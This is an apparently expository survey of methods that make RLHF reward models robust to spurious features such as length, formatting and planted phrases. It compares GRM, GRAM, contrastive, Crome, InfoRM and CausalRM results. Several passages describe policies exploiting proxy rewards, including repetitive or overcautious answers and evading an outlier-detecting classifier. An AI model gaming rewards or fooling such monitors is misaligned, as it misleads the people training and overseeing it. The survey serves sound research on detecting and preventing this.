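GRM shows almost no length bias on RewardBench, while FsfairX is 17 points less accurate when the better answer is shorter. GRM still favoured the answer with more exclamation marks 68% of the time and the one with more bold text 65% of the time. These shares alone do not prove bias, since better answers might contain more of both. However, GRM is less accurate when the better answer has fewer exclamation marks, which suggests bias. Its 100% accuracy for bold text is probably based on only a few pairs.

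The small length gap does not mean that GRM ignores style in general. On the hard pairs of *RM-Bench* it was right 45.7% of the time, compared with 49.8% for FsfairX. (Liu and colleagues had measured 43.3% for FsfairX, so scores from the two papers are not interchangeable.)

Shinoda and colleagues then used each reward model to label comparisons and trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels with DPO. The model trained on GRM's labels picked up the preference for bold text and exclamation marks. Its answers became 16% longer and contained 43% more bold markers, and exclamation marks rose from 0.42 to 0.50 per answer. With FsfairX's labels, answers became 22% longer and contained 26% more bold markers, but exclamation marks fell.

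They also intervened on the encoder by finding neurons whose activity correlated with the five features (1.7% of GRM's neurons) and fixing them at their median values. The share of choices with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. The reward evidently depended on these neurons, most of which were in early layers, but they may also carry information about content. The intervention hardly changed the preference for bold text.

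Pretraining can also introduce biases unrelated to style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models favour different values depending on whether they started from Llama or Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. Because GRM's loss preserves pretrained features, it could preserve these biases too, but nobody has tested whether it does.

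### Generative reward models

A language head that is kept through training might replace the reward head. A model trained with DPO provides a score, β log [p(y)/p_ref(y)]. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with fixed features, such a score can rank every training pair correctly and still fail on tokens absent from training. A reward head can generalise to those tokens through the features. But Liu and colleagues found that DPO models beat models with reward heads by 2 to 5 points on *RM-Bench* when both were trained on the same comparisons. The DPO models did worse than those with reward heads when the score left out the reference model's probabilities.

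GRAM uses the language head differently. The model reads a prompt with two answers and writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write both answers from the prompt, without preference labels:

L₁ = −log p(y_a, y_b | x).

In the second stage, GRAM learns to predict the correct letter from labelled comparisons, with a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1. This label smoothing is equivalent to adding 0.1 times the gap between the two letters' scores to the Bradley–Terry loss, which discourages overconfidence. Unlike GRM, GRAM stops training on text generation before the preference stage.

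For the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the reward head with a written letter raised the RewardBench average from 74.1% to 80.0%, and the full GRAM method reached 85.1%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 72.8% to 78.8% and then to 83.6%. Omitting the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, so most of GRAM's gain over an ordinary reward model does not come from the text loss.

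In their tests of exploitation, Wang and colleagues avoided one weakness of the GRM experiments by training the gold model on AlpacaFarm and the proxies on a different preference dataset. In best-of-n sampling, the baselines' gold scores fell once the KL divergence exceeded 3, while GRAM largely avoided the decline. After PPO, GPT-4 preferred the GRAM-trained policy's answers to those of a fixed baseline system 12.6% of the time. The rate was 5.3% for a policy trained with a reward model that used GRM's SFT loss, and 4.6% before PPO. GRAM's rate was still 11.1% after adjusting for length, so longer answers explain little of its advantage. The researchers did not measure the effects of bold text or exclamation marks.

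One experiment tested whether the content of the unlabelled text matters. All versions of the reward model had 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries for the second stage. Accuracy on new summaries was 67.4% when the first stage contained no summaries, 71.6% when it used a general mixture that included some, and 74.7% when it used only summaries.

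## Language reward models with a contrastive loss

A text-generation loss preserves features that help predict text, including style. A contrastive loss can instead train the encoder to separate good answers from bad ones. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) added a contrastive loss to reward models for mathematics and for conversation in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*.

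### How the loss uses two answers

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The encoder produces features h_t at every token t. At each step, the method picks two random tokens i and j from the preferred answer, with i before j, and makes their features more alike. It also picks a token m from the preferred answer and a token n from the rejected one, and makes their features less alike. The contrastive loss is

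L_con = −log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log[1 − σ(cos(h_m, h′_n))],

where h′ denotes features of the rejected answer and cos is cosine similarity. The reward head reads the features at the last token, and training minimises L_pref + 0.5 L_con. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss has one negative at a time and no temperature.

An encoder that gives every token the same features has a contrastive loss of 1.63, while the minimum is 0.63, so representation collapse doesn't minimize this loss. The encoder reaches the minimum when all features of the preferred answer point one way and those of the rejected answer point the opposite way. The loss therefore applies the preference label a second time, at many points in the answer, which makes it auxiliary only in a loose sense, like the DPO versions of GRM's text loss.

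### The value-function argument

Nath and colleagues borrow the loss from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to reach a goal state g. Suppose a function f learns to tell states that really follow a state s from states drawn at random. With unlimited data, the best f is

f(s, g) = log [p(g follows s) / p(g)].

For a fixed goal, p(g) is constant, so exp(f) is proportional to the chance of reaching g from s. If only reaching g earns reward, this chance is the value of s. In a reward model, s is a partly written answer and g is a good finished one, so similarity to g should indicate how promising the partial answer is.

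The argument fits the language version only loosely. The cosine similarity f lies between −1 and 1, so exp(f) can vary by at most a factor of about 7, while chances of success can vary far more. The negatives also come from a rejected answer to the same prompt, not from random states. The similarity is probably closer to a running estimate of whether an answer belongs with the preferred ones.

The researchers compute a value after training by using the average last-token features of all preferred training answers as the goal. On partial solutions to mathematics problems, similarity to this goal correlated with the reward at 0.98 to 0.99. The reward head therefore used almost the same direction in feature space that the contrastive loss had shaped. With a multi-layer reward head, the correlation fell to between 0.87 and 0.92.

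### Results in mathematics and conversation

For mathematics, the researchers used 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 problems from the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Another model wrote all the solutions. In each pair, the preferred solution had the right final answer and the rejected one did not, so the labels marked correctness, as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues.

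The table gives each 7-billion-parameter reward model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The researchers treat the last five test sets as unfamiliar to the reward model. The last two columns show the results of changing where the loss gets its goals, tokens j and n.

| Test set | Preference loss only | With contrastive loss | Goals from arbitrary answers | Goals from the last tenth of answers |
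|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.841 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 | 0.696 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.775 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.860 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.729 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 | 0.761 |

The contrastive loss raised AUROC on every set, by up to 0.09. When the goals came from arbitrary answers, often to other problems, nearly all the gain disappeared, and AUROC fell below the baseline on four of the five unfamiliar sets. An encoder can separate answers to different problems by topic, just as encoders in Sokoban separated games by their walls. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing a good and a bad answer to the same problem.

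Restricting the goals to the end of each answer lowered the MAWPS result by as much as the largest gain in the table. The researchers chose their final method using these same test sets, so the published gains may be a little too high.

The contrastive reward also scored unfinished solutions more accurately at most points, and its accuracy rose more steadily as more of the solution was included. In best-of-50 sampling on MATH, the solution with the highest contrastive reward was correct 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary reward and 40.2% for an average sample. Discarding every solution whose similarity to the goal ever fell below zero, then taking a majority vote, raised accuracy on MATH from 55.6% to 59.6%. This rule removed about two thirds of the solutions, including some correct ones.

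PPO on the contrastive reward made the policy more accurate than its starting model on all seven test sets, while PPO on the ordinary reward made it less accurate on four of them. On average, the contrastive reward led to accuracy 1.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary reward did. DPO on the solution pairs nearly matched the contrastive reward on GSM8K and MATH, but fell below the starting model on the other five sets.

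The researchers also trained for five times as long to look for exploitation. Accuracy did not collapse with either reward, and on MATH it ended at 46.5% with the contrastive reward and 45.2% with the ordinary one. Since the ordinary reward did not lead to over-optimization either, this experiment can't show that the contrastive loss prevents it. One possible exploit remains, since Nath and colleagues note that an incomplete answer can score highly if it looks likely to end well.

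For conversation, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Helpful-Harmless, a set of comparisons between assistant replies. The contrastive loss raised test accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5%. They did not train a policy on this reward.

### Correctness or style?

The loss strengthens any feature that separates the two answers in a pair. Suppose someone asks how fast a train travels if it covers 60 km in 1.5 hours. The preferred answer sets out numbered steps and reaches 40 km/h, while the rejected answer is one plain line giving 90 km/h. In a simplified encoder, let x be 1 throughout a correct answer and −1 throughout a wrong one, and let z be 1 for numbered steps and −1 for plain text. The contrastive loss is then:

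| Features the encoder computes | Styles differ | Both answers use numbered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (x) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Style only (z) | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| Both, equally strong | 0.63 | 1.01 |

An encoder that ignores correctness does as well as one that represents only correctness when the styles differ, but encoding style increases the loss when they match.

Swapping the styles, so that the correct answer is the plain one, leaves the first column unchanged, because the loss depends on whether the answers differ and not on which style was preferred. If people prefer numbered steps in half the pairs and plain text in the other half, style doesn't help predict preferences, so encoding it lowers the contrastive loss but not the preference loss. Removing this incentive requires matching the styles of the two answers in each pair, not just balancing styles across the dataset.

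The loss should favour a consistent style over a running count of words, because tokens i and j come from different positions in the same answer, where the count would differ. These are inferences from the formula, and Nath and colleagues did not measure whether their reward depends on length or style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) later used their method as a baseline in a comparison that includes length, which the next section covers.

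The better policies in mathematics are good evidence that the reward encodes something related to correctness, since a change of style alone would not produce more right answers. The Helpful-Harmless gain is harder to interpret because human labellers may favour certain styles.

### What different negatives teach

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of training pairs changes a reward in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained the reward models to score a human-written image caption above a "negative", such as the same caption with one colour changed, so no person has to label the pairs. Most of the reward models are a single linear head on a frozen model that processes images and text, so the pairs can change only how the head weights existing features. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026)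 trained a text reward model to score real continuations of web documents above continuations of other documents.

For negatives drawn independently of the caption they are compared with, Li and colleagues prove that the ideal score is

s(y) = (1/β) log [p(y) / q(y)] + C,

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of caption y among the positives and the negatives for that image, and β and C are constants. Any difference between the two groups, relevant or not, therefore affects the score.

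In one experiment, the negatives were captions of other images. A fully trained model ranked 99% of the caption pairs correctly but did no better than the untrained model on a benchmark of human preferences. It had relied partly on length and style. In another experiment, the negatives were captions that a model had written for the same image, and the head learned to recognise human authorship. It was right only 36% of the time on the benchmark, where models wrote both answers. In best-of-16 sampling, it chose captions that mentioned more objects missing from the image than randomly chosen captions would.

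Changing one word in a caption keeps author, style and length the same, but pairs of equal length don't teach a reward to ignore length, because they provide no information about it. About two thirds of the edited captions had exactly the original length, yet the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for heads on a 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for heads on an 8-billion-parameter one. The preference for longer captions could come from the edits that shortened captions, or from comparisons between unrelated captions, because the loss compares each original with the negatives for all eight images in its batch.

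Even among edits that change a single fact, the choice of edits affects what a head judges well. Li and colleagues trained one head on edits that CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, could detect, and another on edits it could not. The two heads had almost the same accuracy on the main benchmark categories (60.3% and 59.7%). On a second benchmark, the first head was better at spotting hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%) and worse at judging reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

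Another head was trained on the policy's own mistakes, using a program that checked the policy's outputs and paired successes with failures. When this head chose the best of 16 sampled captions, the share of captions with imaginary objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than when the policy's single most likely caption was used. On the second benchmark, its accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for a head trained on edited captions. The same measure of hallucination was used to label the training captions and to test the results, so captions may not have become more accurate in other ways.

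### Editing one attribute of an answer

In the two-feature reward r = w₁x + w₂z, where x is causal and z is spurious, training on a pair that differs only in x leaves w₂ unchanged. Equal-length caption edits therefore don't teach a reward to ignore length. To make the reward ignore z, researchers must add pairs that differ only in z and are labelled equally good, which push w₂ towards zero. If the answer with more of z always loses, training can push w₂ below zero, so that the reward penalizes z instead of ignoring it.

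Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine the first two kinds of pair in a method called Crome. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. These pairs get ordinary preference labels. For the ties, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use, and adds the loss

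L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between their scores. This loss is lowest when Δ = 0. Nobody has to list the spurious features, because the two answers already differ in many of them.

A reward model could satisfy the ties by giving all off-topic answers the same score, yet still use style to rank answers that address the question. The results suggest that training did more than teach the model to score off-topic answers equally. In one experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 85.2%. On a version of the benchmark with paraphrases, irrelevant comments and other changes that preserve meaning, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 67.9%. Better judgement in general could account for more than half of the second gain, since accuracy also rose on the unchanged benchmark.

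Versions of Crome with ties beat the version without them on average, as the two-feature example predicts. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On the altered benchmark, the best ties came from rewriting a rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward chose in best-of-n sampling. It preferred Crome's answer 28% of the time and the ordinary reward's 14% with n = 4, and 45% and 22% with n = 32. The rest were ties. GPT-4 preferred Crome's answer about twice as often in both cases, so these results don't show that the ordinary reward deteriorates faster as selection becomes stronger.

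In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much reward models rely on particular features. They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or vagueness, and compared the reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three human judges on 100 pairs per feature. They then rewrote rejected answers to contain more of one feature and fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original preferred answers over them.

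| Added feature | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, so further training against these features overcorrected. With 100 pairs per feature, the two increases could also be due to chance. In the new pairs, the answer with the feature was always labeled as worse, as with the third kind of label in the two-feature example. Such labels would suit vagueness, which people usually dislike, better than lists, which people often want.

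*DynaCF* (2026) uses edits to reweight existing comparisons instead of adding new ones. It removes a surface feature from the preferred answer, for example by cutting repetition, and measures how much the reward model's margin changes. Comparisons that depend heavily on such features then get less weight in training. An edit must keep most of the original wording, and if no edit of an answer passes the checks, the comparison keeps its full weight. The method therefore can't correct for a spurious feature that can't be removed without changing the answer's content.

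## Language reward models with a bottleneck, reconstruction or adversarial loss

Training on edited answers can teach a reward model what to ignore, but someone must first decide what to edit. Bottleneck and adversarial losses are meant to discard irrelevant information without anyone having to specify it. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits how much information about an answer can reach the reward head. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which divides the features into two parts and lets the reward depend on only one.

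### How InfoRM charges for information

InfoRM places a small, noisy layer called an information bottleneck between the encoder and the reward head. Let X be the two answers, S the features that come out of this layer, and Y the label recording which answer people preferred. The aim is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

The first term measures how much information the features carry about the preference. The second measures how much information they carry about the answers beyond the preference, and β controls how heavily the objective penalizes it.

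Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. For each of 128 features, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation v. The feature's value is then μ + vε, where ε is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β [K(s⁺) + K(s⁻)],

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the noisy features of the preferred and rejected answers, and g is the reward head. K is the KL divergence between an answer's features and pure noise:

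K = Σ ½(μ² + v² − 1 − log v²), summed over the features.

A feature with μ = 0 and v = 1 has no penalty, because it contains no information about the answer. A precise feature with μ = 2 and v = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. At β = 0.1, which worked best, one such feature in each answer adds 0.76 to the loss, more than the preference loss of an untrained model (0.69). The encoder therefore has to use noisier features. The bound penalizes all information about an answer, including the part that predicts the preference.

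### What the bottleneck keeps

Consider a yes-or-no cue, such as whether an answer contains a list, and suppose that only one of the two answers has it. The answer with the cue wins with probability p. If no other feature gives the same information, encoding the cue as +m in one answer and −m in the other, with small m and v = 1, adds βm² to the loss. The best reward head then lowers the preference loss by about (2p − 1)²m². The cue is worth encoding only if

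(2p − 1)² > β.

At β = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps a cue only if it agrees with more than 66% of the labels (p > 0.66), so it removes weak cues whether they are spurious or causal. It would keep length if annotators chose the longer answer 70% of the time, but remove a causal feature that agreed with only 60% of the labels.

Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck should discard length because people care about detail, not length itself. This works if the encoder can detect detail. Suppose people prefer the more detailed answer 90% of the time, and the more detailed answer is also the longer one 80% of the time. Length then predicts the preference 74% of the time, but it adds no information once the encoder has detected which answer is more detailed. An encoder that can't detect detail would keep length, since 74% is above the threshold.

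When a causal and a spurious feature are equal throughout the training data, as in the two-feature example, an encoder can swap one for the other without changing μ or v on that data. The loss is therefore the same, and InfoRM's objective does not favor the causal feature.

### Policies trained on InfoRM

To test exploitation, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 20,000 comparisons, trained reward models on those labels, and then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on each reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising, and flipping 25% of the labels made the decline worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without flipped labels. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward helped up to a weight of 0.001, but the resulting policy still did worse than InfoRM's. The gold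 reward model and the other models learned from the same collection of data, so, as in the GRM tests, a bias in the gold reward model would count as quality.

Miao and colleagues also trained on human preferences and compared the policies at each method's best settings. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer 49.0% of the time and the answer of a policy trained on an ordinary reward with a KL penalty 19.5% of the time. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained on the ordinary reward. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. But repetitive text was one of the common exploits, so the shorter answers may reflect less exploitation overall.

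*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models. InfoRM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on RewardBench, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 on *RM-Bench*, where style favors the incorrect response in many pairs. This is little evidence that the bottleneck removes reliance on style, though an average over all pairs could hide a larger gain on those pairs.

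An outside test of InfoRM was less favourable. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained policies with several reward models and averaged each policy's accuracy over nine benchmarks. The InfoRM policy scored 62.8%, the same as before training, while a policy trained with an ordinary open-source reward model scored 63.3%. One trivia benchmark accounts for the difference: the InfoRM policy scored 30.6% on it and the other policy 49.0%. On the remaining eight, the InfoRM policy averaged 66.8% and the other 65.1%.

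### Exploits as outliers

InfoRM's compressed features can also help detect exploitation. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark answers that were overcautious, off-topic or repetitive. Most of the marked answers were outliers in InfoRM's features, far from the answers the policy gave before training. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were often normal answers.

Their first detector groups the policy's answers into clusters. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before training, then adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. During training on an ordinary reward, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. The researchers suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

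The 2025 version uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)],

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the features before training. This measures distance in standard deviations. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats the two shifts alike, and it did not separate the exploits from normal answers. For normally distributed features, a chi-squared test on D² gives the probability that an answer from before training would lie at least as far out. The share of answers for which this probability is below 1% measures how severe the exploitation is.

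During policy training, Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D(s) from the reward as a penalty. This penalty allows any wording that keeps the compressed features in a familiar range, whereas the usual KL penalty discourages unlikely wording. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy and how often it preferred a policy trained on an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

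| Language model | Helpfulness, InfoRM | Helpfulness, with distance penalty | Harmlessness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

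On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's bottleneck alone did not prevent exploitation, and with two of the four language models it lost to the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Adding the distance penalty prevented exploitation and reversed those two losses. The distance penalty helped less when training included fewer harmlessness prompts, which made exploitation rarer. In that setting, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 26.3% of comparisons against InfoRM alone on helpfulness prompts and lost 24.0%.

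Tien and colleagues also penalised departures from familiar data, but their policies learned to exploit the classifier that measured the departure. InfoRM's penalty is a fixed formula on features that the reward already uses. Any exploit of the reward must change those features, because the reward depends on nothing else, but it need not produce outliers. A policy could make every answer as long as the longest tenth of its earlier ones without the detector flagging many of them. The detector could also flag an answer that is unusually good, as the lower bound did in Breakout. Low outlier counts under the distance penalty are not independent evidence of success, because the penalty trains the policy to reduce the same distance that determines the count.

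### How CausalRM divides the features

CausalRM maps the encoder's output h to two sets of noisy features. The 128 features in φ_c should be causal, and a linear reward head reads only these. The 512 features in φ_n should hold everything else, such as length and style. Training minimises

L = L_pref + λ_c K(φ_c) + λ_n K(φ_n) + λ_rec ‖h − D(φ_c, φ_n)‖² − λ_adv L_adv.

- K(φ_c) is InfoRM's charge for information. Without it, φ_c could copy everything in h.
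- The reconstruction term trains a decoder D to rebuild h from both parts. Without it, the encoder could leave φ_n empty, and information that did not fit into φ_c would disappear.
- L_adv is the preference loss of a second head, the adversary, which tries to predict preferences from φ_n. Without it, features that matter to people could end up in φ_n, where the reward cannot use them.
- K(φ_n) limits how much information the unused part can hold.

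The adversary is trained to minimize L_adv, and the encoder to maximize it. A gradient reversal layer between φ_n and the adversary lets a single update train both. The layer passes φ_n forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the update improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make them worse. If the encoder succeeds completely, the adversary can only guess, and its loss is 0.69.

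### Can an adversary on the unused part clean the used part?

Suppose again that annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time. If φ_n contains length, the adversary can reach a loss of 0.61. Removing length from φ_n raises that to 0.69, which lowers the encoder's total loss by 0.004 at CausalRM's setting of λ_adv = 0.05. But the decoder still needs length to rebuild h, and can then get it only from φ_c. Putting length in φ_c also lowers the preference loss, because length predicts the labels. The adversary and the reconstruction loss therefore push a spurious feature that predicts preferences into the wrong part, φ_c, which is used to compute the reward.

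The adversary usefully stops causal features from ending up only in φ_n. It might also affect φ_c indirectly, because the reversed gradient continues into the language model that computes h. If that model then encodes length less strongly in h, φ_c and φ_n both contain less information about it. But the same would happen to a causal feature, since the adversary's gradient depends only on whether a feature predicts the label.

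The CausalRM paper proves that φ_c recovers the causal features, up to a reversible transformation, assuming that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features and that φ_c has the same distribution in all of them. If φ_c depended on a spurious feature, its distribution would differ between at least two environments, which contradicts the second assumption. However, no term in the loss enforces that assumption, and training uses one preference dataset without dividing it into environments, so the theorem does not show that this training procedure separates causal from spurious features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) takes a related approach, also with theoretical guarantees. It first tries to recover the non-spurious variables, then trains a reward model on those alone.

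### Four reward models compared

The CausalRM paper compares its method with an ordinary reward model, the contrastive model of Nath and colleagues, and InfoRM. Within each task, all four used the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first is for data like the training set and the second is for unfamiliar datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary | Contrastive | InfoRM | CausalRM |
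|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics, % | 67.9 / 83.0 | 68.3 / 82.2 | 66.1 / 82.5 | 70.1 / 85.6 |
| Accuracy in conversation, % | 70.6 / 59.7 | 71.1 / 60.7 | 70.8 / 59.8 | 72.3 / 62.3 |
| Correct answers by the trained policy, % | 67.8 / 83.1 | 72.5 / 88.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 | 74.0 / 89.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a planted phrase, points | 11.4 / 5.8 | 8.9 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Score falls when a correct final answer becomes wrong, % of cases | 65.0 | 70.1 | 29.1 | 86.1 |

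Before reinforcement learning, the mathematics policy solved 66.9% of familiar problems and 80.0% of unfamiliar ones. The contrastive reward ranked solutions to unfamiliar problems slightly less accurately than the ordinary reward, but the policy trained on it solved 5.4 percentage points more of them than the policy trained on the ordinary reward. CausalRM's policy did only slightly better than the contrastive one. As training continued, the learned reward rose for all four policies, but accuracy rose only for CausalRM's and fell by varying amounts for the other three.

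InfoRM's policy collapsed because it often left out the boxed final answer that the grader checks. The last row of the table suggests that the reward caused this omission, although it looks like a formatting problem. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one without changing the rest of the solution, InfoRM's score fell in only 29% of cases. A reward that hardly responds to the final answer does little to train the policy to write one. The same test is the best evidence for CausalRM, because it changes one causal feature directly. CausalRM's score also rose in 87% of cases when a wrong final answer was corrected.

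For conversation tasks, the language model Qwen3-Max compared the policies' answers. On familiar prompts, it rated the answers from CausalRM's policy better than the contrastive policy's in 42.3% of comparisons and worse in 16.1%. Against InfoRM's policy, CausalRM's won 45.5% of comparisons and lost 16.9%. Two other language models used as judges also favoured CausalRM.

The researchers grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for InfoRM. The ordinary, contrastive and InfoRM rewards mostly gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual preference for length. Longer solutions may also belong to harder problems, and the test did not vary length while holding content fixed.

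The planted-phrase test is meant to measure sycophancy, but the phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", contains no flattery. In training, the researchers added it to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In testing, they added it to both 30% of the time. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time, so by the calculation above InfoRM's bottleneck should have kept the phrase as a feature. InfoRM still lost far less accuracy than the ordinary reward. The bottleneck's noise may have limited how far any single feature could move the score, even one worth keeping.

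CausalRM also did better than two methods that receive the spurious feature explicitly. One trains separate heads for quality and length, and the other penalises differences in the distribution of rewards between groups, such as long and short answers. Their scores varied more with length than CausalRM's (0.12 and 0.09). On familiar data with the planted phrase, their accuracy was 66.7% and 67.1%, compared with 70.6% for CausalRM.

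### Removing one loss at a time

The researchers removed each part of CausalRM in turn. The table shows accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

| Version | Mathematics | Conversation with planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1 / 85.6 | 70.6 / 61.2 |
| No division into two parts | 66.1 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 57.3 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 / 83.1 | 70.2 / 58.6 |
| No adversary | 67.0 / 81.5 | 67.3 / 57.2 |
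| No charge on φ_c | 67.3 / 81.1 | 70.1 / 57.1 |
| No charge on φ_n | 64.0 / 81.6 | 63.9 / 59.0 |
| No charge on either | 60.4 / 74.6 | 46.0 / 48.0 |

Removing the adversary also raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13. So the adversary helps in practice, even with a phrase that it should have pushed into φ_c. It may do this by moving more causal information into φ_c, making the reward depend less on the phrase. Decoding the phrase and the length from φ_c and φ_n would test this more directly than measuring accuracy does.

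Other rows are hard to reconcile with a clean separation of features. Removing the penalty on φ_n, which the reward does not use, hurt performance on familiar data more than removing the penalty on φ_c. Without either penalty, accuracy with the planted phrase fell to 46%. The phrase is equally common in preferred and rejected test answers, so a reward that relied only on it would score about 50%. The lower score suggests that training went wrong more generally. The losses may therefore help partly by stabilising training of the shared language model, regardless of whether each feature ends up in φ_c or φ_n. The researchers did not train policies on the versions with losses removed, so we don't know which loss accounts for the better policies.

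The version without a division has the same scores as the InfoRM baseline, for which the paper gives a penalty weight of 0.1. CausalRM's λ_c is 0.001. If these are the same model, it differs from CausalRM in penalty weight by a factor of 100, as well as in lacking the division. The paper also reports that CausalRM's accuracy falls when λ_c reaches 0.01. Part of InfoRM's poor results, including its insensitivity to the final answer, could therefore come from too strong a bottleneck. At a weight of 0.001, a lone cue is worth keeping even if it agrees with only 52% of the labels, so CausalRM's bottleneck should remove very little.

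### Naming the feature to remove

Li and colleagues object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because nothing in the loss refers to it. Their method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), applies an adversarial loss to the features that the reward actually uses. Let Δφ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let b record a named bias, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A classifier q learns to predict b from Δφ, while the encoder minimises

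L_bias = average over i of [ log q(b_i | Δφ_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | Δφ_i) ],

where i and j run over the comparisons in a batch. The loss is positive if a comparison's features predict its own b better than they predict the b of other comparisons. It is zero if they reveal nothing about b. Unlike CausalRM's adversary, this one can act on a spurious feature in the part that matters, but someone has to name the feature.

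DIR removed most of the bias toward formatting. After training on data with a few false labels that favoured bold text and lists, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, these rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is ideal. Accuracy rose in three of four RewardBench categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth. DIR had less effect on length bias, reducing the correlation between score and length only from 0.53 to 0.47, even though the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

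Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of training pairs, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then added it to every rejected answer in a test set. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7% for an ordinary reward model, from 86.4% to 84.0% for InfoRM, and from 87.2% to 86.2% for DIR. InfoRM thus gave most of the protection that DIR did, without the phrase being specified in advance. At 70%, the phrase is only slightly above the bottleneck's threshold, so compression should help here.

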